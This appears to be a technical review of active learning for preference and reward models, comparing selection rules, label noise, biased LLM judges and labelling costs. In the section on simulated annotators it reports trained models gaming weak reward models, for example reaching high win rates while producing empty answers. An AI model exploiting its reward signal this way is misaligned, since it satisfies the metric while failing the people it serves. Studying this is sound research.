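*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tests a method called PreferenceEKF on simulated control tasks rather than language. PreferenceEKF matched or beat four other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, both in accuracy for a given number of labels and in how well its probabilities matched the outcomes. The policies trained on its reward models were only competitive with those trained on the others. Some of the improvement in a reward model may therefore not carry over to the system that uses it, and Zhao and Jun say this is an open question for language models too.

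### Do network gradients add anything to diversity?

Lin and colleagues' method, ActiveDPO, uses the language model's own gradients. They trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the current model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs of answers, and each rule chose 50 of these pairs. A public reward model labelled the chosen pairs and later graded the trained model's answers to 100 prompts.

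Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random choice, Muldrew and colleagues' rule, and APO, which assumes a linear reward. They report higher average rewards for ActiveDPO across the models and tasks. They give these results as curves too, and they don't mention repeated runs in the text.

In one of the six combinations of model and task, all the rules ended at about the same reward. Lin and colleagues expect such convergence on very noisy datasets. They also find that selection tends to matter less for larger models, so the method may help less on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They also measured how often the trained model's answers beat the initial model's, and there they claim a general lead for the method only in the last few rounds.

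Two of the three baselines are less informative than they look. Lin and colleagues ran APO in its original form, which never regenerates the answers, while the other rules chose from answers the model had just written. ActiveDPO may therefore have beaten APO because its answers were fresher. The rule of Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. Random choice is therefore the main baseline, and the experiments did not include plain uncertainty sampling or a diversity rule that takes little compute.

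A comparison with a diversity rule that needs little compute would be especially useful for ActiveDPO, which is close to a diversity rule itself. Picking the pair with the largest gᵀV⁻¹g and then updating V is a step-by-step way to maximise the determinant of Σ ggᵀ plus regularisation. This is nearly the det(Σ ggᵀ) rule that did worse than D-optimal selection in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, but with adapter gradients in place of last-layer features. The same rule on last-layer features needs no backpropagation and might have done just as well, but neither study compares the two versions.

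Lin and colleagues have evidence that the best labels depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on separate parts of a dataset, then trained both models on each of three sets of preference labels. One set gave the second model its highest win rate and the first model its lowest. This is a good reason to compute scores from the model being trained, but it doesn't favor gradients over last-layer features, which can also come from that model.

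An older method got large savings from diversity without computing any gradients for selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, started from a disappointing record: in a 2022 study, BALD had done no better than random choice on language-model preferences. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term:

score = BALD uncertainty + β × prompt diversity.

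The rule measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several small networks on top of a frozen language model. The diversity term is high when a prompt has few close neighbours in the language model's feature space, and it falls as the rule selects nearby prompts. The developer sets β to balance uncertainty and diversity.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on a pool of 92,858 existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They chose 320 comparisons at a time for 75 rounds and repeated the experiment with five seeds. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out Reddit comparisons, and 68% fewer on comparisons of news article summaries, which weren't in the pool. After about 24,000 labels, the model trained on BAL-PM's choices matched one trained on the whole pool.

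BALD alone again showed no benefit over random choice on Reddit, so the whole saving there depended on adding diversity. The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, most of them in several comparisons. Roughly 30% of a typical BALD batch repeated a prompt already in it, and one prompt appeared more than ten times in the first batch. The diversity term nearly eliminated these repeats.

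A determinant over g might not have prevented them. Anything two outputs share because they answer the same prompt cancels in g, so two comparisons from one Reddit post can look as different as comparisons from two posts. BAL-PM measures diversity over the prompts themselves, whereas D-optimal design measures it over g.

Diversity alone wasn't enough either. Removing the uncertainty term made BAL-PM worse on both datasets. Replacing BALD with ordinary predictive uncertainty, the measure behind uncertainty sampling, also made it considerably worse. Melo and colleagues attribute this to label noise, which BALD discounts and predictive uncertainty doesn't. People typically agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons.

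The 33% has some qualifications:

- The baselines didn't include the cheapest fix for repeated prompts, which is to choose at random but take each prompt only once. If every prompt had the same number of comparisons, 14,000 random labels would reach only about 9,300 of the 14,000 prompts, so this rule might have captured part of the saving for free.
- Melo and colleagues used 33,083 further labelled comparisons to tune the method and decide when to stop training. An expert project couldn't afford that. The same β worked for both datasets and all model sizes, however, and changing it tenfold did little harm, so a developer might get away without tuning.
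- Log-likelihood rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct rankings. The saving could be smaller or larger for a developer who cares only about rankings.

The saving on Reddit was still 31% to 33% with larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. This is consistent with the convergence that Lin and colleagues saw with larger models, because in BAL-PM the large model only supplies fixed features, and the part that learns from the labels stays small.

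These experiments give good support for combining diversity with a measure of the model's uncertainty. It is still unclear whether gradients from the deeper layers improve on last-layer features, and much of the extra computation is justified only if they do.

### How strong is random choice?

The least favourable evidence comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They studied online training, in which the language model keeps writing new answers and learning from labels on them. Following Muldrew and colleagues, they first selected the prompts on which the language model's answers had the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins.

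Oh and colleagues tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The simulated annotators ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The researchers gave both rules the same labelling and training budgets and ran each combination with three seeds. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the annotator preferred the trained model's answer to the initial model's.

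Oh and colleagues conclude that selection gives no consistent advantage, and their own tables are harsher than that. Of the 27 combinations of task, annotator and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17. It led by more than the two standard deviations added together in ten, and the selection rule never did. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions:

| Annotator and judge | Win rate with random choice | Win rate with selection |
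|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the model trained on selected pairs was no better than the starting model, even after selection had used the entire labelling budget.

Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. Selection sometimes prevented a large loss, but not reliably. In the harmlessness task with a safety reward model as annotator, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 percentage points on average after training on random pairs and none after training on selected pairs. The standard deviation for random choice was 15.9 points, which suggests that a single run had collapsed. On general instructions with the weak reward model, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice.

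Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for why random choice does so well. First, answers freshly written by the current model already form a varied and relevant pool, so a random sample of them is informative. Second, a capable model may need only a change of style, which it can learn from almost any broad sample of preferences. Using the selection rule lengthened each cycle of choosing and training from 9 seconds to 181, because it required generating and scoring a larger pool.

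These experiments don't test a gradient or information score, because the rule uses neither g nor H. Its second step prefers exactly the pairs that Fisher information down-weights. In the running example, that step would pick C, while D-optimal design picks B. A failure of this rule is therefore weak evidence against scores that would have chosen different pairs. Oh and colleagues list diversity rules and hybrids such as BADGE among the alternatives they didn't try.

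If random choice is as strong as their study suggests when a model learns from its own fresh answers, a gradient score has to beat it in that setting too, and still beat it when the annotator changes. D-optimal selection succeeded in a different test, where a small reward model learned to rank a fixed collection of answers. That result may not mean that a policy trained with the reward model would improve.

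The results also make wins over the rule of Muldrew and colleagues less impressive, because beating a baseline that often loses to random choice is weak evidence that a method works well. Researchers also disagree about what the rule is. Lin and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all take its preference-certainty step to mean choosing the pairs with the largest margins. *CoAct (2026)*, which combines human and AI labels, attributes to the same 2024 paper a rule that chooses the pairs with the lowest certainty. These rules select from opposite ends of the ranking, so different papers' results for this baseline may not be comparable.

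### Gradient and influence scores on other tasks

Researchers still test gradient and influence scores, but on other problems. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop? (2026)* tests BADGE as one way to choose which TikTok comments to label for hate speech. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models (2025)* uses BADGE to choose examples from which a small language model learns to imitate better answers.

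In the second paper, the correct answers were available, so the researchers could compute the gradients that training would actually use without having to guess the labels. But they got better results with gradients from the small model's own answers. An accurate forecast of the training gradient therefore isn't always the best guide to what is worth training on. It's unclear whether this holds for comparisons, which have two possible labels rather than countless possible answers.

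*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning (2026)* is the most relevant recent work on influence. Its method divides each batch among several selection rules and gives larger shares to the rules whose labels have helped most. It measures that help either by retraining the model without a rule's latest labels and seeing how much validation performance falls, or by estimating the effect with influence functions. In one setup on CIFAR-10, influence estimates gave 70.2% accuracy and retraining gave 70.5%. Influence estimates matched or beat retraining on four of five other tasks, and the whole procedure ran 2.5 times as fast with them.

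This method uses influence only after the labels exist, so their signed effects don't cancel as they do for unlabelled candidates. A developer of a reward model could similarly split the first few batches between D-optimal selection and random choice, rather than choosing one at the start, and use influence on a validation set to see which was producing more useful labels. But the experiments so far don't include reward models, and a validation set large enough to tell the rules apart would also take expert time.

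### What simulated annotators leave out

Melo and colleagues could use real human labels because they chose from a fixed pool of outputs that people had already judged. When a language model writes new answers every round, as in ActiveDPO, researchers have to keep hiring people or simulate their labels. Simulation is far cheaper, but it changes what the experiment measures.

The same model often supplies both the labels and the grades, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues. If that model has a bias, such as favoring confident openings, a learner that picks up the bias gets higher grades for it. A selection rule that helps the learner pick up the bias faster will then look like a better rule.

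Oh and colleagues show that a model's win rate can be high even when training has made it worse in other ways. With the weak reward model as annotator on the harmlessness task, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting point 98% of the time after training on random pairs, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same annotator, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. In another run, Gemma-2B learned from the safety reward model to write shorter and shorter answers. By step 500, all sixteen sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%.

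That weak annotator is the same public reward model that Lin and colleagues used to label and grade the WebGPT answers. ActiveDPO trained on only 50 labels a round, which probably limited this kind of exploitation. Still, a higher average reward from this reward model is poor evidence that people would prefer the answers, and Lin and colleagues report no separate check of general ability.

The choice of measure can also reverse the order of the rules. With GPT-5-mini as annotator on harmlessness, random choice gave all three language models a higher win rate than selection did, but lower benchmark accuracy. Melikidze and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training a separate reward model on the chosen labels and scoring it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

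A simulated annotator can also be too consistent. If it always prefers the output that its reward model scores higher, it gives the same answer every time, even on a near tie. People are less reliable on such pairs. When experts split 60 to 40, it takes about 65 independent judgements for the majority vote to pick the preferred output 95% of the time. Simulation can therefore make rules that seek out close pairs, especially uncertainty sampling, look better than they would with human labels. Predictive uncertainty made results worse on the human labels of Melo and colleagues, which is consistent with this.

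Some simulated comparisons would make little sense to a person. Shen and colleagues found that each label was more informative under all eight rules when outputs to different prompts could be paired, and that uncertainty sampling gained the most. A reward model can compare a recipe with a legal summary because it gives each a number, but an expert would have to decide what it means for one to be better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single scale of quality across prompts. This assumption is most plausible when the prompts are close variants of each other.

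None of these studies collected new labels from domain experts. The human labels that Melo and colleagues used are about summaries of Reddit posts and news, which most people can judge. Selection might help more in specialist work, because each label costs more and the early model has less relevant knowledge, or it might help less, because the features of a general language model may not capture what the specialists are looking at.

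### The comparisons side by side

The number of runs limits how small a difference these experiments can detect. Suppose a rule's win rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from run to run, which is typical of the more stable results from Oh and colleagues. The gap between two rules then has to be about 7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level with three runs per rule, or about 4.4 points with five. Belakaria and colleagues reported a gain of up to 5% in win rate for SHARP, and only over unselected pairs. Whether a gain of that size is significant could depend on the number of runs.

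| Study | Rule tested | What learns | Annotator | Seeds or runs | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | D-optimal selection on last-layer features | Small reward model on embeddings from 2B to 8B models | Existing reward model, which also grades | 5 | Best of eight rules and the most stable; no stated saving | No gradient length, BADGE or influence |
| Zhao and Jun | Confidence width minus margin | Preference model on fixed features from a small language model | Existing human labels | 50 | More accurate than five other rules | Features never change |
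| Lin and colleagues | ActiveDPO | Language models of 2B to 7B | Public reward models, which also grade | Not stated | Higher average reward; no lead at the end in one of six cases | No uncertainty sampling or cheap diversity rule |
| Melo and colleagues | BALD plus prompt diversity | Small networks on frozen 7B to 140B models | Existing human labels | 5 | 33% and 68% fewer labels than random choice | No random rule that takes each prompt once |
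| Oh and colleagues | Entropy, then largest margin | Language models of 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 models, which also grade | 3 | No consistent gain over random choice | No gradient, information or diversity score |

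## When does a high score pick a bad or useless label?

Every selection score so far takes its inputs from the reward model: the features behind g, the probability p and the record of past labels in H. If these inputs are wrong or don't measure something the developer needs, labeling the top-ranked comparison can waste an expert's time.

### Outliers

Suppose the reward model has a third feature that measures garbled text. Ordinary outputs score zero on it, so no past label has involved it. Its weight is still zero, and its entry in H is just the regularisation, say 0.5. In a candidate pair, the two outputs match in formatting and factual support, but the first scores six on garbling and the second scores zero. The gradient difference is (0, 0, 6), the margin is 0 and p is 0.5.

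This garbled pair scores higher than all three earlier candidates. Its expected gradient length is 3.0, against 1.68 for C, and its D-optimal gain is log(1 + 0.25 × 36 / 0.5) = 2.94, against 0.468 for B. But any expert would pick the clean output, and the label would change only a weight that has no effect on comparisons between ordinary outputs.

The factor p(1 − p) does not help here, because a model that was not trained on garbled text predicts p = 0.5, where the factor is largest. After one label and a full refit, the model gives the garbled output a 4% chance of winning. The gain from a second such pair is then 0.56, still more than B's. The gain from a third is 0.33, so two labels are wasted before B ranks first. A language model's features may include many directions that are active only in broken outputs, and each could waste a label or two.

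Targeting realistic outputs works better, because the garbled pair's BAIT gain is zero if the target comparisons contain no garbled text. But the original form of BAIT uses the whole unlabelled pool as the target, including broken outputs. Suppose 1% of the target comparisons resemble the garbled pair and the rest are between outputs that differ by one point of factual support. The garbled pair's average BAIT gain over the target is then 0.171, about twice B's 0.081. The two gains are equal when about one target comparison in 210 resembles the garbled pair.

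*Distribution Aware Active Learning* (2018) takes a softer approach, adding a term for how typical an item is so that outliers score lower. Both remedies can also exclude unusual outputs that matter, such as a rare dosing error. A language model in training can also drift toward outputs that the target leaves out, as Gemma-2B did when it learned to give empty answers in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. If garbled outputs have a weight of zero, the reward model wouldn't penalise a language model that started producing them. One label on the garbled pair may therefore be worth buying, but ten wouldn't be.

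Filtering removes the outliers before selection starts. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested it on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They had found that eight active learning methods did little or no better than random choice across five models and four datasets. To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer throughout training. Confidence stayed low for 25–30% of the examples, and the selection methods picked these heavily in the early rounds.

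Few of these examples were labelling errors. In a sample of 100 from two of the datasets, all belonged to recognisable groups, such as questions that require reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol means. People can answer many of these questions, but the models could not learn them. Uncertainty rules picked them because the models stayed unsure, and diversity rules picked them because they looked different from the rest.

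When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. At least two-fifths of the examples in the removed half weren't outliers, because outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so some of the improvement may have come from removing easy examples. The filter needs the correct answer to every example in the pool, which a developer who has yet to buy labels doesn't have. Karamcheti and colleagues used it only for diagnosis. A developer can apply simple filters for broken text, but those wouldn't remove questions that the reward model's features can't represent.

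### Disputed labels

A prediction of one half can mean that the reward model lacks data or that the experts disagree. Suppose two more features each have a weight of zero and an entry of 1 in H. The first records whether a medical answer warns of a dangerous drug interaction, and every expert wants that warning. The second records how much detail the answer gives, and the experts are evenly split on whether more is better. The outputs in the "warning pair" differ by two points on the first feature, and those in the "detail pair" differ by two points on the second.

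| | Warning pair | Detail pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length before any labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length after eight labels | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| D-optimal gain before any labels | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| D-optimal gain after eight labels | 0.083 | 0.105 |

Before the experts answer, each score is the same for both pairs. After all eight answers on the first pair favor the warning, the model is confident about that pair. The eight answers on the detail pair split four to four, so p is still 0.5, and selecting by expected gradient length would keep choosing this pair indefinitely. The detail pair's D-optimal gain falls because H includes its eight labels, but it is still higher than the gain for the warning pair.

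Repeated labels distinguish the two cases. If five experts judge the detail pair independently, they split three to two 62.5% of the time. If each expert has a 90% chance of preferring the warning, they split three to two on that pair only 8% of the time. The experts have to judge the same pair, because a split across five different pairs might come from a property that the features leave out but the experts agree about.

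A noise model can also lower the score of a disputed pair. If the answers to a pair are s times as noisy as usual, the model can use p = σ(d/s) instead of p = σ(d), and the label's information becomes p(1 − p)ggᵀ/s². With s = 2, the detail pair's initial D-optimal gain drops from 0.693 to 0.223. However, s is hard to estimate before anyone has answered.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to predict disagreement from the outputs. In two datasets where several people had judged each pair, they found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of the pairs. Most of the disagreements they examined came from taste or unclear prompts. Verbosity contributed to 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the outputs to only 14% and 24%.

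Standard Bradley-Terry reward models couldn't identify the disputed pairs. When Zhang and colleagues treated a small predicted margin as a sign of disagreement, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The models often predicted a clear winner where people had disagreed. A developer who avoids pairs with p near one half would still pay to label many disputed pairs.

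Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each output's reward, and flags pairs whose means are close relative to the spread. It raised the area to 0.615 on one dataset and 0.582 on the other, and predicted preferences just as accurately. It still spots disputes only modestly well, and training it required several people's labels on each pair.

Label noise seems less damaging than one might fear when a correct answer exists and annotators sometimes miss it. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on three small tabular datasets, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Errors were either equally likely for every label or more common near a decision boundary. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling led by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the learning curve. On one dataset, errors concentrated near the boundary cut this lead by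 about one point more than uniform errors did. They had no clear extra effect on the other two, and the average lead never fell below zero.

Uy also compared the boundary errors with errors spread uniformly, at a rate that gave uncertainty sampling about the same number of wrong labels. He found no evidence that wrong labels near the boundary did more harm than wrong labels elsewhere. If they don't, the problem is how many wrong labels a rule collects, and checking some of the labels is a natural response. But the simulation kept each label's chance of error below 45%, so it never included an even split with no correct answer.

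Other experiments support buying some labels twice. *ActiveLab* (2023) lets the selection rule pick either a new example to label or an old one to label again. In its tests, this was at least as accurate as labelling only new examples, and second opinions appeared to be vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) found that relabelling randomly chosen examples did little for a model trained on random examples but visibly helped one trained on actively selected examples. This would be expected if active selection collects more doubtful labels.

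Relabelling the detail pair can't produce a correct answer. Once the developer knows that experts split, they can either train on the split or give the experts clearer instructions about how much detail the answers should have.

### Confident mistakes

Expected gradient length undervalues confident mistakes because it relies on the reward model's own p, and the problem gets worse as p approaches 1. Suppose the model has learned to reward an assured tone, with a weight of 2.3, and the first output in a pair leads by two points on tone alone, so the margin is 4.6 and p is 0.99. An expert would pick the second output, which is less assured but correct.

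The expected gradient length is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.04, a fifteenth of B's, although B's g is just as long. The expert's actual answer would give a gradient of length 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, fifty times the score. The D-optimal gain has the same problem. If the tone weight's entry in H is 1, the same as for factual support, the gain is 0.039, a twelfth of B's. Yet this one label would lower the tone weight from 2.3 to about 0.7.

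Treating both labels as equally likely raises the gradient-length score to 1, but it raises the scores of confident correct predictions just as much. SHARP, the score from Belakaria and colleagues, also treats the labels as equally likely, but it ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling, so it gives the tone pair only 1.02, just above its minimum of 1.

If the model is overconfident because it has seen few labels, averaging over plausible weights helps a little. With an entry of 1 in H, the tone pair's margin is 4.6 give or take 2, and the average probability is about 0.95 rather than 0.99. Weighting the labels by this average triples the expected gradient length to 0.125, but B still scores higher, at 0.73 by the same calculation. If the weight came from hundreds of labels by people who liked an assured tone, H would be large in that direction and averaging would change almost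 nothing.

Choosing comparisons at random doesn't depend on p. If the model is confidently wrong about 5% of the pool, a random sample of 60 comparisons will include at least one of these mistakes about 95% of the time. The sample also shows how often the model's 99% predictions are correct across the whole pool, which selected labels can't show.

### Labels from a biased judge

A developer could get a second opinion from a language-model judge, which is much cheaper than an expert but has its own biases. The developer can calibrate the judge by adjusting its probabilities to match human labels on a reference sample, but selection can undo that adjustment. Suppose the judge favors long answers, and the longer answer is better in half of the reference pairs. The judge's errors then partly cancel. If the selection rule mostly picks pairs in which the longer answer also has better factual support,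 the errors no longer cancel, and the reward model learns to overvalue factual support.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, account for the bias when choosing comparisons. They model the human preference with the usual margin, and the judge's preference with

judge's margin = human margin + wᵀa,

where w describes the ways in which the judge might deviate on this pair and a holds the unknown sizes of the deviations. A judge's label gives information about both the reward weights and a. With P as the information about the reward weights, D as the information about a, and C as the overlap between them, the useful part is

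effective information = P − C · D⁻¹ · Cᵀ.

Four comparisons with p near one half, each between outputs one point apart in factual support, give P = 1. If the better-supported output is also one unit longer in all four, C and D are both 1 and the effective information is zero, because we can't tell from the labels whether the judge likes support or length. If the better-supported output is longer in three and shorter in one, C falls to 0.5 and the effective information is 0.75. If it is longer in two and shorter in two, C is zero and the effective information is 1. A D-optimal rule that ignores the bias would score all three batches equally.

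The method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), picks the comparisons for the judge before seeing any answers. It chooses them to minimise the remaining uncertainty about the reward weights, giving priority to the weights that affect the final policy. It then fits the human and judge labels together.

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They used stored judgements from 17 language models and tried budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They mainly measured regret, which is how much worse a policy based on the learned reward would do than one based on a reference reward fitted to separate human labels.

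| Rule for choosing judge labels | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random choice | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% less regret than the same design without the adjustment and 19% less than D-optimal design. It helped most with judges whose biases overlapped heavily with the features that predict human choices. Uncertainty sampling left the reward model worse than it was before any new labels. Differences in accuracy were tiny, and NAOD wasn't significantly more accurate than random choice. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human ones, D-optimal design had slightly lower regret than NAOD, but the difference wasn't significant.

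An expert project would struggle to collect enough data for this method. Du and colleagues learned the description of each judge's biases from 8,575 earlier comparisons that both people and the judge had labelled, and they didn't count these in the budgets. Adjusting for bias with a poor description can be worse than not adjusting at all. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted design when the description came from 240 or 480 earlier comparisons. The two did equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

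### Better reward model or better policy?

A correct, informative label can still serve the wrong goal. On one of Uy's datasets, with clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which depends on how well the model ranks the items, by 2.2 points. A similar conflict arises between the accuracy of a reward model and the quality of the policy, the language model that the developer trains with the same labels.

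Melikidze and colleagues measured both in ActiveUltraFeedback, a system for choosing which pair of answers to label for each prompt. It estimates every answer's reward with 20 small networks on top of a frozen model, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. They proposed two rules that look for large gaps in quality:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two random sets of plausible rewards. It takes the best answer according to one set and the worst according to the other.
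- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest optimistic probability that one answer beats the other, using the top of the first answer's plausible range and the bottom of the second's.

They compared these with several existing rules on about 60,000 prompts. InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) is designed to pick two strong answers. DeltaQwen uses no annotator. It always pairs a large Qwen model's answer with a small one's and treats the large model's answer as the winner. A language-model judge gave the quality scores in the table, on a scale of 1 to 5. The policy gain is the average improvement on four benchmarks after DPO training, and the reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, both on a scale of 0 to 1.

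| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to the information scores. Its labels produced a reward model at least as good as the one from random choice, but a much worse policy. It mostly chose answers from small, old models, whose erratic quality made their rewards hard to predict. Such comparisons can help a reward model recognize bad answers, but they give the policy few good answers to learn from. DTS had the opposite problem, since it paired good answers that differed little.

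The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did well on both measures, but the policy result is more reliable. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better policies than random choice with 60,000. Over five repeats with different random seeds, the policy gains averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random choice. The reward-model gains in those repeats averaged only 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as for random choice in the main comparison. The repeats may have used different settings, but they cast doubt on the reward-model advantage. Even in the main results, reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

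The policy advantage also depends on the training method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, the gain from random choice rose from 0.046 to 0.123.

Melikidze and colleagues argue that large gaps give cleaner labels, but very large gaps may also make those labels less informative. Zhao and Jun regard near ties as the informative comparisons because their outcomes are the most ambiguous. For pairs that differ in one feature, Fisher information peaks at a somewhat larger margin, 2.4, and falls to a fifth of that peak at a margin of 6.

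One argument is about the reward model and the other is about the policy. The reward model may give one answer a 99% chance of winning while the policy's implicit margin for the same pair is still near zero, as it is for every pair at the start of DPO. The label then adds almost no information to the reward model but still gives the policy a full-sized update. If experts prefer the first answer with probability π, the average update at a margin of zero is (π − ½)g. This is 0.45g when 95% of experts agree and 0.05g when 55% do, so the clear pair moves the policy nine times as far in the preferred direction.

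But if the expert's choice is that predictable, the developer may not need an expert to make it. DeltaQwen had the best policy gain in the table without buying any labels, but by far the worst reward-model gain. Assuming that a larger model's answer is better is riskier in a specialist field, where experts may not prefer it. ActiveUltraFeedback built its 20 networks on a frozen model that was already a strong reward model, so a developer starting in a new field would find it harder to tell which answers are far apart in quality.

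A rule can also find large gaps only if the pool of answers contains them. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the fifteen largest of their thirty answering models, DRTS produced much worse policies, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with all thirty. Oh and colleagues took their pairs from a single model answering the same prompt, which may explain why they got no consistent benefit from choosing the largest margins.

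In NAOD, Du and colleagues target the policy more directly by weighting each direction of the reward parameters in proportion to how much the policy's answers to the same prompt vary in that direction. If every answer the policy might give is equally well formatted, an error in the reward model's weight on formatting can't change which answer the policy favors, so reducing that error adds nothing to a label's score. This works like BAIT with the policy's likely answers as the target. In a simulation where one of two features mattered four times as much to the policy as the other, removing the weighting increased the policy's loss at every budget tested. However, the weighting relies on an estimate of the policy, and further training can change which answers the policy gives.

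## When is the extra computation worth paying for?

A selection score is worth computing if the labels it saves would have cost more than the extra work it causes:

share of labels saved × number of labels × price of a label > added cost of scoring, retraining and delay.

The number of labels here is how many the developer would need with the best rule that takes little computation, and the saving must be measured against that rule too. Suppose a gradient score needs 33% fewer labels than random choice, but random choice limited to one comparison per prompt already needs 20% fewer. For every 100 labels needed with random choice, the simple rule needs 80 and the gradient score 67. The gradient score therefore saves 13 labels in 80, or 16%, and the developer could get the rest of the reduction without the extra computation.

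Lin and colleagues justify the extra computation in ActiveDPO by arguing that human annotation typically costs far more than selection, though they give no prices. They are probably right about the relative costs, but selection must also save more on labels than it costs. For example, if scoring costs 3% as much as the labels but saves only 2% of them, it loses money.

### Prices

Simple labels are cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, human labels for TikTok comments with a median of 14 words cost $0.083 per comment, including the platform's fee. Several people labelled some of the comments, so one judgement cost about five cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, estimates that a comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes ten seconds to five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates labour costs alone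 at $1.30 to $1.55 per crowd-labelled sample, by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project by the number of samples.

Careful comparisons take longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to rank two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison.

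Specialists' hourly rates vary widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor hires about 30,000 professionals to train AI models. The research firm Sacra reports that Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, and that payments to contractors make up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. On those figures, a client would pay about $130 for an hour of an expert's time, or $65 for a half-hour review.

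Computing prices are easier to find. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an Nvidia H200, a processor often used for training language models, at $5.40 an hour on demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H200s at $5.97 to $6.87 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200's market price at $6.88 on November 28, 2026, up 14.7% in a week, and the older H100's at $2.95. At $7 an hour, nine hours on an H200 cost as much as a half-hour expert review.

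### Two projects

Suppose a developer is considering a score based on adapter gradients for two projects:

- The crowd project would need 10,000 comparisons with the best cheap rule. At $1.30 each, they cost $13,000. The developer buys them in 20 rounds of 500.
- The specialist project would need 500 comparisons that take half an hour each. At $65 each, they cost $32,500. The developer buys them in ten rounds of 50.

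In each round, the developer scores 20,000 candidates, which takes 2.2 hours at the 0.4 seconds per candidate that Min and colleagues reported. Five GPU-hours a round should cover scoring, retraining and fresh gradients for the earlier labels. Computing then adds $700 to the crowd project and $350 to the specialist one. An engineer also spends a week building and checking the system, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour. These figures assume, for now, that no expert has to wait.

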